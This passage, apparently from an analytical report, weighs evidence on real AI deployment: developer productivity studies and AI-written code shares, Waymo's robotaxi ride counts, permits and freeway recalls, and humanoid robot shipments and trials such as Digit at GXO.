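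Holding back even a few tasks can greatly distort the result. Suppose nine tasks take five hours each without AI and four and a half with it, and a tenth takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. AI cuts the total from 65 hours to 42.5, a saving of 35%. If the developer holds the tenth task back from the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more than the raw results suggest, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, started from an overall speed-up of 6% and got about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large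 speed-up.

METR is considering assigning whole developers, rather than single tasks, to work with or without AI. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make volunteers even harder to find. Developers' reluctance to work without AI shows that they value the tools, but it is weaker evidence that the tools save time, since developers in the first trial mistakenly thought AI was saving them time.

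### A company that set out to double its output

Company records avoid this problem because nobody has to volunteer. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the pull requests merged per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

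The company roughly reached the goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The typical pull request also grew, so developers did not simply split the same work into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This gave a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026, and could have come from better models, automatic code review or something unrelated to AI. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average gain at 14% and 18%, and neither figure was statistically significant at the 5% level. Those methods probably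 understate an effect that grows with use, but their results show how much the estimated gain depends on the comparison used.

The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. This fits METR's finding of a slowdown on mature projects.

The company's pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier volume, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on in writing fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, automatic reviewers covered 84% of pull requests.

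The number of reversions (changes that a team later undid) per developer rose about 1.4 times, but reversions did not rise as a share of pull requests. This stability in the share is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, teams revert only changes whose faults they notice, and code that is hard to maintain may not cause trouble for years.

The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. By the end of that period it was spending about $19 per pull request, which is little compared with an engineer's pay. But spending grew twentyfold while pull requests per developer grew only 1.7 times.

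Output also grew much more slowly than measured capability. Pull requests per developer doubled in a little over 13 months. A time horizon that doubles every 130 days would have grown about ninefold in that time.

### From lines of code to releases

After a pull request is merged, more steps remain before anyone uses the product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied those steps using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

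The study covers three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, synchronous agents edit files while the developer watches, and asynchronous agents work on a task alone and return the result. The table shows the estimated combined effect of all three as a multiple of output before adoption.

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
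| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Both totals are sums of separate estimates. The estimates for autocomplete come from people who subscribed in 2022, and those for agents come from people who adopted them in 2025. The release figure leaves out asynchronous agents, which could not release software themselves.

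The estimates also average each developer's percentage change, which gives occasional contributors as much weight as frequent ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but the total rises by only 11%. Synchronous agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

People may also adopt a new tool just as they are about to do more work. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues studied developers who adopted Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if that rise were entirely due to timing, it would explain only a small part of the 109% average rise with synchronous agents.

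More software also reached the public, but people did not use more of it. The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. Downloads of new apps did not rise on Google's Play Store or the Chrome Web Store either.

During 2025, the share of new Apple apps that received fewer than ten ratings in three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the extra apps fail to reach users. But their figures are consistent with a modest benefit. If the number of new apps doubled while the share with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least ten ratings would still have risen by a third.

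The extra apps may be poor, or users may have trouble finding the good ones. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which can be valuable without appearing in an app store.

The two studies reach different conclusions about why the gains grow over time. He et al. found that output rose as developers gained experience with AI, and that AI users gained no more than non-users after new models came out. But only 36 developers at the company were still working without AI after the last of these models came out, so that comparison is weak. Demirer et al. followed people who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, and found that their commits rose sharply when a much better model, Claude Opus 4.5, arrived. Early users of autocomplete, whose model did not change during the study, showed no such rise. This is better evidence that more capable models increase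 coding activity, even if much of the increase does not carry through to released software.

### Anthropic's figures for its own engineers

The largest published increases come from Anthropic, which also sells the tools. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. According to the prospectus, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The prospectus does not define "contribution".

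That omission matters because Anthropic had reported only an eightfold increase for the second quarter. If both figures measured the same thing, code per engineer would have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, doubling about every five weeks. A change in what Anthropic counts could explain part of the jump. The Decoder notes that in its June report, Anthropic already put Claude's share at more than 80% of production code, and at more than 90% when scripts and experimental code were included.

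People may be writing more code per engineer than in 2024, even if Claude writes over 90% of the total. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of 45 times as much code, people would still be writing 4.5 times as much per engineer as in 2024. They would be writing no more than in 2024 only if Claude's share were nearly 98% or higher, which is consistent with "over 90%".

Anthropic's research staff reported a smaller gain in useful work than the eightfold rise in the volume of code. In a poll of 130 of them, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, according to The Next Web. METR's first trial is a reason to treat even that estimate with caution.

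AI can write a large share of code while raising output only slightly, because it may write code that people would otherwise have written themselves. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised code contributions by only 3.6%. TechSpot reports that Google's share of AI-written code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% in late 2025 and 75% in 2026. That share cannot double again because it cannot exceed 100%.

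Code volume has no such limit, but it measures value poorly. If two programs do the same job equally well, the shorter one is usually better because it has less room for faults and is easier to change. AI agents tend to write longer code than necessary, so they can raise the line count without adding anything useful. An engineer who replaces 1,000 confusing lines with 200 clear ones improves the product while shrinking it.

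### How the slowest stage limits output

Even good code adds little if the rest of the work does not speed up. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours, half for coding and half for deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 5 hours instead of 50, and the feature takes 55 hours. The team can produce 100/55, or about 1.8 times, as much as before. In general, if coding takes a share s of the time and becomes k times faster, output rises by a factor of

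1 / (1 − s + s/k)

With s at one half, output can at most double, however fast coding becomes. If AI-written code needed more checking, so that review, testing and planning took 70 hours instead of 50, the feature would take 75 hours and output would rise to only 1.33 times its original level. This is a realistic worry, since maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed automatic tests.

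The table shows how output can level off even as one skill improves exponentially, if coding speed doubles every year and coding is half the work at the start.

| Year | Coding speed | Output if other work never speeds up | Output if other work doubles in speed every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.9 | 6.4 |

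In the last column, output keeps growing exponentially, but in the long run it doubles only every two years, at the pace of the slower work.

The calculation assumes that people can move the time they save to other stages. If separate teams write and review the code, and the reviewers are already fully occupied, faster coding only lengthens the queue for review. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers could have handled 1.5 times as many pull requests at their old workload, not 3.1 times as many. The company kept up mainly by automating review.

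Demirer and colleagues fitted a more flexible version of this idea to their data. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ measures how much the next stage depends on what it receives, and ρ measures how well more code can make up for limited human effort. The best fit for autocomplete was θ = 0.75 and ρ = −3, so extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and from this the formula predicts 1.55 times as many files changed, compared with 1.51 measured. Applying the formula to four more steps lowers the prediction to 1.09 for releases, compared with 1.10 measured. Close agreement is expected because the researchers chose θ and ρ to match these results.

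With those values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files changed by only 59%. Synchronous agents raised it by 187%. They could exceed that limit because they also do some of the work that comes after writing the code, such as coordinating changes across several files. The limit on output can therefore rise as AI takes over later stages.

Deciding what to build is harder to hand over to AI than writing the code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Faster coding may still help people decide what to build, since a team that can build three rough versions in a day can try them on customers before choosing one.

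## Operating records of robotaxis

Robotaxi passengers pay directly for the work the AI does, so a count of paid rides measures deployment in the strict sense. In software, by contrast, code written by AI often goes through several people before customers use the product. California also requires robotaxi operators to file figures with the state, which outsiders can use to check the companies' announcements.

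### From a motorway near Munich to paid rides

In 1987 Brooks attended a talk that showed the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns's self-driving car on a freeway outside Munich. He thinks the public began to see such cars as practical only in 2007, when DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its Urban Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles on mock city streets. In 2012 he rode onto Highway 101 and back in a car from the Google project that became Waymo.

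The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses passenger services in the state. Its records show that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, received the first permit for a driverless pilot service in June 2021 and the first for full driverless deployment in June 2022. Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023) reports that the company passed a million miles with nobody at the wheel in January 2023. The state fully approved both companies' services in San Francisco that August, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. Cruise stopped operating within months because of safety and regulatory problems, while Waymo grew.

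| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Dickmanns's car drives on a freeway near Munich | By 1987 | |
| DARPA Urban Challenge | 2007 | 20 years |
| Google's prototype takes Brooks onto Highway 101 | 2012 | 5 years |
| Waymo opens a driverless service to the public near Phoenix | 2020 | 8 years |
| California fully approves driverless taxis in San Francisco | August 2023 | 3 years |
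| Waymo reaches 500,000 paid rides a week | March 2026 | 2 years 7 months |

The lag depends on the start and end points chosen. The San Francisco approval came 36 years after Munich and 16 years after the Urban Challenge. Ars Technica's *Autonomous vehicles were supposed to cut traffic* (2026) counts just over a decade from DARPA's races to Waymo's first commercial service in California, but those cars still had a safety driver. It also puts investment in the technology at $100 billion or more.

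Dickmanns demonstrated freeway driving first, but it reached customers late. A freeway taxi has to do much more than stay in lane on an open freeway. Waymo began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025, and the state stopped them a year later.

### Waymo's announced rides

Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026 (Oh, *Waymo's now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* (Levin) gives the figure for April 2025.

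| Date | Weekly paid rides | Doubling time since previous row | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 50,000 | | |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 months | 17,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 6 months | 19,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 11 months | 23,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" | Unknown | Unknown |

The August 2024 figure fits California's records. Monthly trip counts in *Visualizing Waymo's Rise In Ridership* come to about 70,000 rides a week in California alone, and Waymo also operated in Phoenix.

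Rides grew tenfold in the 22 months to March 2026, which is 3.3 doublings, or one every 6.6 months on average. But each doubling took longer than the last, so the average is too long for the start of the period and too short for the end. The last column is much steadier. Waymo added rides at a slowly rising pace, which is faster than linear growth but much slower than exponential growth at the early rate.

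Cumulative totals make the slowdown harder to see because they can never fall and a bad quarter barely changes them. Waymo's driverless mileage grew from 1 million in January 2023 to more than 270 million in June 2026, doubling about every five months. Over the last six months of that period, it grew from 171 million, a doubling time of about nine months.

In February 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said she expected a million paid rides a week before the end of the year. Weekly rides would have to double from the March figure in about nine months. They would reach 1.3 million if they grew at the average pace since May 2024, about 880,000 at the previous year's pace, and about 700,000 if the weekly total rose by 23,000 each month. Meeting the target therefore required growth to pick up again.

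Waymo has almost certainly missed the target. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that in November the company was still describing its volume as more than half a million rides a week, though the true figure could be well above that. Alphabet, Waymo's parent, gave no weekly figure on its July and October earnings calls, according to FutureSearch, a site that publishes machine-written forecasts. FutureSearch's median forecast for the next figure, due in early 2027, is 650,000, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 880,000.

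### California's filings

CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* sets out what operators must file every quarter. The companies supply the numbers themselves, but they must use a fixed format and report in bad quarters as well as good ones. Waymo has had to correct filings that undercounted trips in 2022 and overcounted collisions in 2023. It also withholds some details, such as the number of trips in each neighbourhood.

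The filing for the third quarter of 2026 shows 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week, a record for the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that this was 50% more than a year earlier. At that rate, rides double about every 20 months. According to Donnelly, rides grew by about 182% in the year to September 2025, a rate that doubles them every eight months. The yearly increase in monthly rides also fell, from about 650,000 in the year to September 2025 to a little over 500,000 in the year to September 2026.

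Waymo gave 4.08 million rides in the third quarter of 2026, 3% fewer than in the second. Weekly rides averaged about 288,000 in July and August, then rose 24% in September. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* lists 3.9 million requests for the last quarter of 2025, of which Waymo fulfilled 95.5%, or about 3.7 million. Rides therefore rose by only about 10% over the next three quarters.

An average over a longer period can give a very different growth rate. Abdelhalim (2026) analysed about 14 million trips from the same filings in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*. Streetsblog (2026) reports his finding that the service had grown by an average of 15% a month since August 2023, which means it doubled every five months. Growth of 50% a year is only 3.4% a month. Both figures are correct, but projecting the 15% forward would now give a badly wrong forecast.

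The choice of measure matters as much as the period. In the third quarter, rides fell by 3%, but the miles Waymo drove in California rose by 18%, to 33.3 million. Most of the extra miles were driven without a rider, and the share of such miles rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. Miles with a passenger rose by about 4%, because the average trip got longer.

The California figures allow a rough estimate of the missing national total. The state's weekly rides peaked at about 330,000 in April, shortly after Waymo announced 500,000 nationally, so the rest of the country accounted for roughly 170,000. If ridership outside California had not changed by September, the national total would have been about 527,000. The total was probably higher because Waymo had opened more cities by then, but only very fast growth outside California would have brought it near a million.

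### Why growth slowed

The freeway suspension is the cause with the clearest dates. In May 2026 Waymo stopped carrying passengers on freeways nationwide after its cars had driven into closed construction zones. *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* (Miller, 2026) counts more than a dozen such incidents, which led to a recall and a software update in June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that freeway trips began to return at the end of July. California rides were low during the pause and recovered after it, so the pause probably explains much of the summer dip. It cannot explain why growth was already slowing in the first quarter.

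Permits better explain the longer slowdown in California. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which decides where driverless cars may operate, approved a much larger territory on 21 November 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. Waymo then needed the CPUC's approval to carry passengers there. It applied in late January, and the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) granted the request on 14 August, nearly nine months after the DMV's approval. About two of those months passed before Waymo applied. The wait also kept Waymo from charging for rides in its new vehicle, the Ojai, as Ars Technica's *Free Waymo rides in California?* (2026) explains.

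During that time Waymo had to find more customers in the same places. The filings list 1,796 census tracts (small areas used for counting the population) both at the end of 2025 and in the second quarter of 2026. The third-quarter filing lists 6,298. These tracts make up the area for which Waymo reports, and it may not have given rides in all of them yet.

A shortage of cars probably did not hold Waymo back last summer. Its fleet kept growing, and the miles its cars drove without an assigned ride rose by 50% in one quarter. Some of those cars may have been used to prepare for new areas or may have been waiting in the wrong places, so riders in one district could have faced long waits while another district had spare cars. Waymo also fulfilled 95% of requests in 2025, which suggests that it had enough cars, though people who see a high price or a long wait may never make a request.

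Weak demand is harder to rule out. Waymo's September rides equalled about 6% of the 25 to 27 million trips that Uber and Lyft together provide in California each month, so it has not run out of people who take taxis. But in its older territory, it may already serve most of the people willing to pay its prices. Prices and waiting times by neighbourhood would help separate the effects of demand from those of supply, but the public filings do not include them.

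Some of the fall in percentage growth needs no special explanation. If a company adds cities and cars at a constant rate, its percentage growth falls every year because the same addition is a smaller share of a larger total. To keep doubling every six months, Waymo would have had to add twice as many cars, depots and trained staff in each six-month period as in the one before.

The freeway problem recurred in November. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 on the 5th, and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic on Highway 280. On the 11th the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo again stopped freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026,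 *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, both for entering closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The last quarter of 2026 will therefore be another poor test of underlying demand.

### The case for faster growth

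Waymo had commercial service in three cities at the start of 2025, ten in March 2026 and 15 by September. It can now expand into Sacramento, San Diego and more of the Bay Area and Los Angeles, and it is testing in London and Tokyo.

Waymo also plans to expand its fleet much faster. It wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to a report by the news site Semafor, cited in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The company recently borrowed $5 billion for expansion, and Hyundai has said it will build tens of thousands of robotaxis for Waymo.

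If each car kept providing about 111 rides a week (500,000 rides divided by 4,488 cars), a fleet of 20,000 would provide 2.2 million, and Waymo would be back to roughly its early growth rate. A fleet of 8,000 would need 125 rides per car to reach a million, which is close to the current 111. The million-ride target was therefore plausible if the cars arrived on time.

Waymo's fleet grew from 3,871 cars in June to 4,488 in November, a doubling time of nearly two years. Reaching 20,000 by the end of 2027 would require doubling about every six months. The nearer goal looks out of reach, since Waymo would have to add some 3,500 cars in about six weeks after taking most of a year to add 1,500. More cars also produce more rides only if there is enough demand, and last summer Waymo had more cars than it could keep busy.

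The next California filings will give a partial answer. A logistic curve fitted to the September totals for 2024, 2025 and 2026 levels off at about 1.7 million rides a month and puts September 2027 just below that. Another year of 50% growth would bring the total to 2.3 million. Three points are very few for fitting a curve, and the ceiling is probably too low because all three come from before the larger territory had much effect. Still, a total near 1.7 million in September 2027, with freeways open and many more cars, would be strong evidence that demand is the problem.

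### Costs and human help

Ride counts do not show whether fares cover costs. Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February 2026 and later also borrowed money. The investment shows that investors expect a large business, but not that Waymo already covers its costs. A fast-growing company may need outside money even if each ride is profitable.

The cost of a ride depends heavily on how busy the car is. If a car and its equipment cost $100,000 and last five years, they cost about $3.50 per ride at 111 rides a week, and $7 at half as many. Charging, cleaning, insurance, depots and software are extra. Empty driving adds to the running costs. In the third quarter, Waymo's California cars drove about 8.2 miles per ride, up from about 6.7 in the second quarter. The passenger was aboard for 4.25 of those 8.2 miles.

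Over the longer period that Abdelhalim studied, the share of robotaxi miles driven with a passenger levelled off at 55% to 57%, close to that of ordinary taxis. Some people in the industry had expected a much higher share. A driverless car still has to get from one passenger to the next, and the operator pays no driver while it waits or circles.

Robotaxi companies also have to pay remote staff, who helped stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. If each intervention took five minutes, the work would fill about 18 eight-hour shifts a day, for some 44,000 daily rides. A conventional taxi company whose drivers averaged 20 rides a shift would need about 2,200 drivers to provide as many. Actual robotaxi staffing must be higher than 18, because many cars may need help at once, and other employees have to talk to passengers and retrieve stuck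 vehicles. Still, remote help looks like a modest expense, and it does not mean that people are secretly driving the cars.

### Other operators

No other American company is close to Waymo's scale. In March 2026, Tesla's robotaxi service operated only in Austin, and few of its cars ran without a human safety monitor. The service has since added cities, but its paid miles fell by 36% between the first and second quarters, according to *Tesla's Robotaxi Numbers Are Heading the Wrong Way* (Mitchell, 2026).

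Tesla's rides in California do not count as driverless service. Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* explains that Tesla runs them under the kind of permit a limousine company holds, so it does not have to file the safety and trip data that Waymo does. Amazon's Zoox has a purpose-built vehicle and permission to test it without a driver, but the terms of California's pilot programme bar it from charging fares. By the definitions used here, its San Francisco service is still a pilot.

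China's largest operator, Baidu's Apollo Go, said it had reached 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, about the same number Waymo had reported six months earlier. A second company operating at that scale is good evidence that driverless taxis do not depend on one firm's engineers or on California's roads. But the figure is more than a year old, and a single total is not enough to tell whether Apollo Go's growth is exponential.

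### Rides as evidence of capability

Waymo's record shows that driverless cars can carry passengers around several large cities more than a million times a month. Waymo says that over its first 270 million driverless miles, it had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because the software keeps changing, so many of the miles were driven by older versions.

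Growth in rides is much weaker evidence that the cars are getting better, since a company could double its rides by buying twice as many identical cars. A failed trip can also count as a ride. Brooks recently took a Waymo that dropped him somewhere other than his house, even though he spent more than 20 minutes on the line with customer support.

Expansion into new territory is stronger evidence of capability, because the system has to cope with unfamiliar streets and weather. Going from three cities to 15 in less than two years would be hard without software that works in new places. The strength of this evidence depends on how much mapping and testing each new city still needs, and whether that amount is falling.

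Construction zones, by contrast, have remained a problem for Waymo. The company knew about the problem in May, recalled its cars, changed the software and gradually resumed freeway trips, but its cars still drove into another closure in November. People routinely handle such closures using cones, signs and a general understanding of roadworks. A car can drive many thousands of miles without encountering one, so a fleet can have an excellent average record and still fail at closures seriously enough to be taken off every freeway.

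The best figures in the filings for measuring progress are rates per mile. Waymo's California cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles in the third quarter, counting any contact, however minor. That was down about 40% from about 10 in the second quarter, and was the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which comparable data exist. But the cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both quarters, or about once every 200 miles.

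Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and Waymo can change the rate of remote help by adjusting how readily its cars request it. The mix of driving also changed, with many more miles driven empty. Even so, the distance between requests for help is the closest public measure to hours between failures, which would best measure progress in other robots. An increase in that distance would be the strongest evidence of progress if the cars were also starting to drive on freeways, in snow and in new cities.

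## Counts of humanoid and industrial robots

Most public figures for robots count only machines, whereas California's robotaxi filings count work done for customers, in the form of rides. This matters most for humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, because many buyers do not want them for labour.

### Humanoid shipments

The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). IDC (2026), another research firm, counted more than 18,000.

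Humanoid robot shipments then nearly quadrupled in a year. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's estimate of 19,100 for the first half of 2026. TechNode puts the same firm's figure for a year earlier at about 5,100, which implies that shipments doubled roughly every six months. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000, also nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Most of the difference between the two totals comes from the two largest makers, the Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree. Counterpoint counted 9,700 AgiBot robots, while Smart Analytics Global estimated 8,400.

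Counterpoint also forecasts more than 50,000 shipments for all of 2026, which it says would be 210% growth. That implies about 16,000 shipments in 2025 and makes it possible to estimate a rough half-yearly series.

| Period | Shipments (approximate) | Multiple of previous half-year |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 5,500 | |
| Second half of 2025 | 10,600 | 1.9 |
| First half of 2026 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
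| Second half of 2026 (forecast) | 28,000 | 1.3 |

Two doublings in a row fit exponential growth but are weak evidence for it. The forecast slowdown may not happen, since recent forecasts have been too low. Global Times' *Morgan Stanley doubles China humanoid robot shipment forecast again* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for 2026 shipments in China from 14,000 at the start of the year to 28,000 and later to 50,000.

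Even so, industry analysts expect growth to slow. Smart Analytics Global forecasts about 60,000 shipments in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, a doubling time of about 16 months. If shipments kept quadrupling every year after 2026, they would pass 15 million in 2030.

### What buyers do with them

Counterpoint puts entertainment, performance, data production and research at more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. Service and guidance, such as working in unmanned pharmacies, made up about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. Smart Analytics Global says industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%, up from about 50% a year earlier.

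Both could be right if they sort robots differently. Counterpoint reports that companies in China widely rent out AgiBot's X2 robots for performances. A robot rented to dance in a shopping centre could be classed as entertainment because of what it does, or as commercial because of who pays for it. Similarly, a robot that practises in a factory to generate training data could count as "data production" or "industrial".

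However, the definitions would have to differ a lot. Service, manufacturing and logistics add up to 37% of Counterpoint's total, so Smart Analytics Global would need to class about half of the remaining robots as industrial or commercial to get above 70%. Counterpoint's categories are more useful for judging whether humanoids can replace labour, because they separate factory work from shows.

A company's own sales records are firmer evidence than either survey. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, according to the prospectus for its stock-market listing, cited in Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Between 70% and 74% went to universities and research institutions, and about 9%, or some 500 robots, went to industry. Unitree is strongest in the research market, so industry probably accounts for a larger share of other makers' shipments. UBTECH,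 which sells mainly to car and electronics makers, has raised its 2026 target for factory robots to 5,000, from 2,000 to 3,000 previously.

Counterpoint's percentages imply that about 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026. Shipments to these sites grew faster than total humanoid shipments, which nearly quadrupled. This is the best evidence in these surveys that humanoids are moving into real work.

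But a robot sent to a factory may still be on trial there, or idle. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) quotes an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids last year and that only a few thousand are working.

Government policy also affects demand. China's 2025 orders for humanoids were worth more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million), and many came from state-owned enterprises, according to Morgan Stanley research cited in *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026). A state-owned power company may buy robots because the national plan favours them, whether or not they save it money.

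### Digit in warehouses and factories

Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, has the longest commercial record. It works in Flowery Branch, Georgia, for GXO Logistics, which runs warehouses for other companies. Digit lifts plastic bins called totes off wheeled robots and puts them on a conveyor. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026) dates the pilot to late 2023 and the commercial contract to June 2024.

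Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* gives the total in its title, but the total means little without the hours the robots worked. Nexithon Technologies found three robots listed for GXO in Agility's slides, but no published figure for totes per hour. If the robots took the 28 months from the contract to October 2026 to move 100,000 totes, together they averaged about 120 a day. A person moving one every 30 seconds would move 120 in an hour. The robots' true rate may be much higher, because they could have passed 100,000 long before October, when GXO was still repeating that figure.

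Agility reports about 98% accuracy at GXO while the robots are "on-task". If that means two in every hundred totes go wrong, 100,000 totes would have produced about 2,000 problems for people to fix. *GXO CEO Patrick Kelleher*, from warehouseautomation.ca, reports that people still correct the robots and check the quality of their work.

GXO has nevertheless ordered more Digit robots, which will start work in early 2027 at two further sites, in North Carolina and Tennessee, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). The order is unusually good evidence, since GXO has had years to find the robot's faults. But Kelleher has said that GXO has not yet earned a return on its humanoids and expects one in a couple of years, so the order reflects his expectation of a return.

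Agility's other customers use Digit on a similarly small scale. After a pilot, Toyota signed a contract for seven robots at its Canadian factories, and it was installing three of them in April. The parts maker Schaeffler says three Digits work in its American plants, while Agility's slides list eight. Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours across all its sites, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*. That is about as many hours as 31 full-time employees work in a year.

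Agility's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $174,362, none of it from selling robots. The company has told investors that one robot might bring in $500,000 over five years, or $50,000 per half-year. At that rate, three or four robots would generate the revenue it reported. Early customers may well pay less than that, which would also matter for judging whether the service is viable.

Agility's largest order is for 1,000 of its next model, Digit 5, for more than $300 million over three years. Nexithon Technologies notes that the customer is a related party, with other ties to Agility, and that the order depends on Agility meeting technical milestones. The order also comes with warrants (rights to buy shares) that take effect as the robots go into service. A buyer with a stake in the seller's success can have reasons to order that an ordinary warehouse does not.

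GXO is also considering deploying up to 1,000 Apollo robots from Apptronik, another American maker, over four years. The plan depends on successful trials, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Apollo has reached 96% of the human benchmark in warehouse test tasks such as assembling kits of parts, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). The first robots would arrive in late 2027, and only if they meet agreed targets for productivity and safety. Until then, the 1,000 robots are an option and should not be counted as deployments.

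### Car plants, electronics lines and Optimus

The American company Figure has published better data on its trial at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Interesting Engineering reports that a robot moved more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in over 1,250 hours during an eleven-month deployment that ended in November 2025. It handled 72 parts an hour and contributed to the production of more than 30,000 cars.

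According to the same report, the robot worked ten-hour shifts daily. But 1,250 hours fill only 125 such shifts, and eleven months contain about 230 weekdays, so the robot worked the equivalent of a full shift on about half of them. Few humanoids can match even that much sustained work on a production line. To judge whether the robot was worth paying for, one would also need to know how often people intervened and how much BMW would pay to have it back.

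AgiBot has placed groups of its G2 robots on production lines at Longcheer, which makes consumer electronics, and Joyson, which makes car components. Nexithon Technologies describes an eight-hour trial in which a robot called G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error, or about one every 13 seconds. The article names the maker as PIABOT, but the robot is probably AgiBot's.

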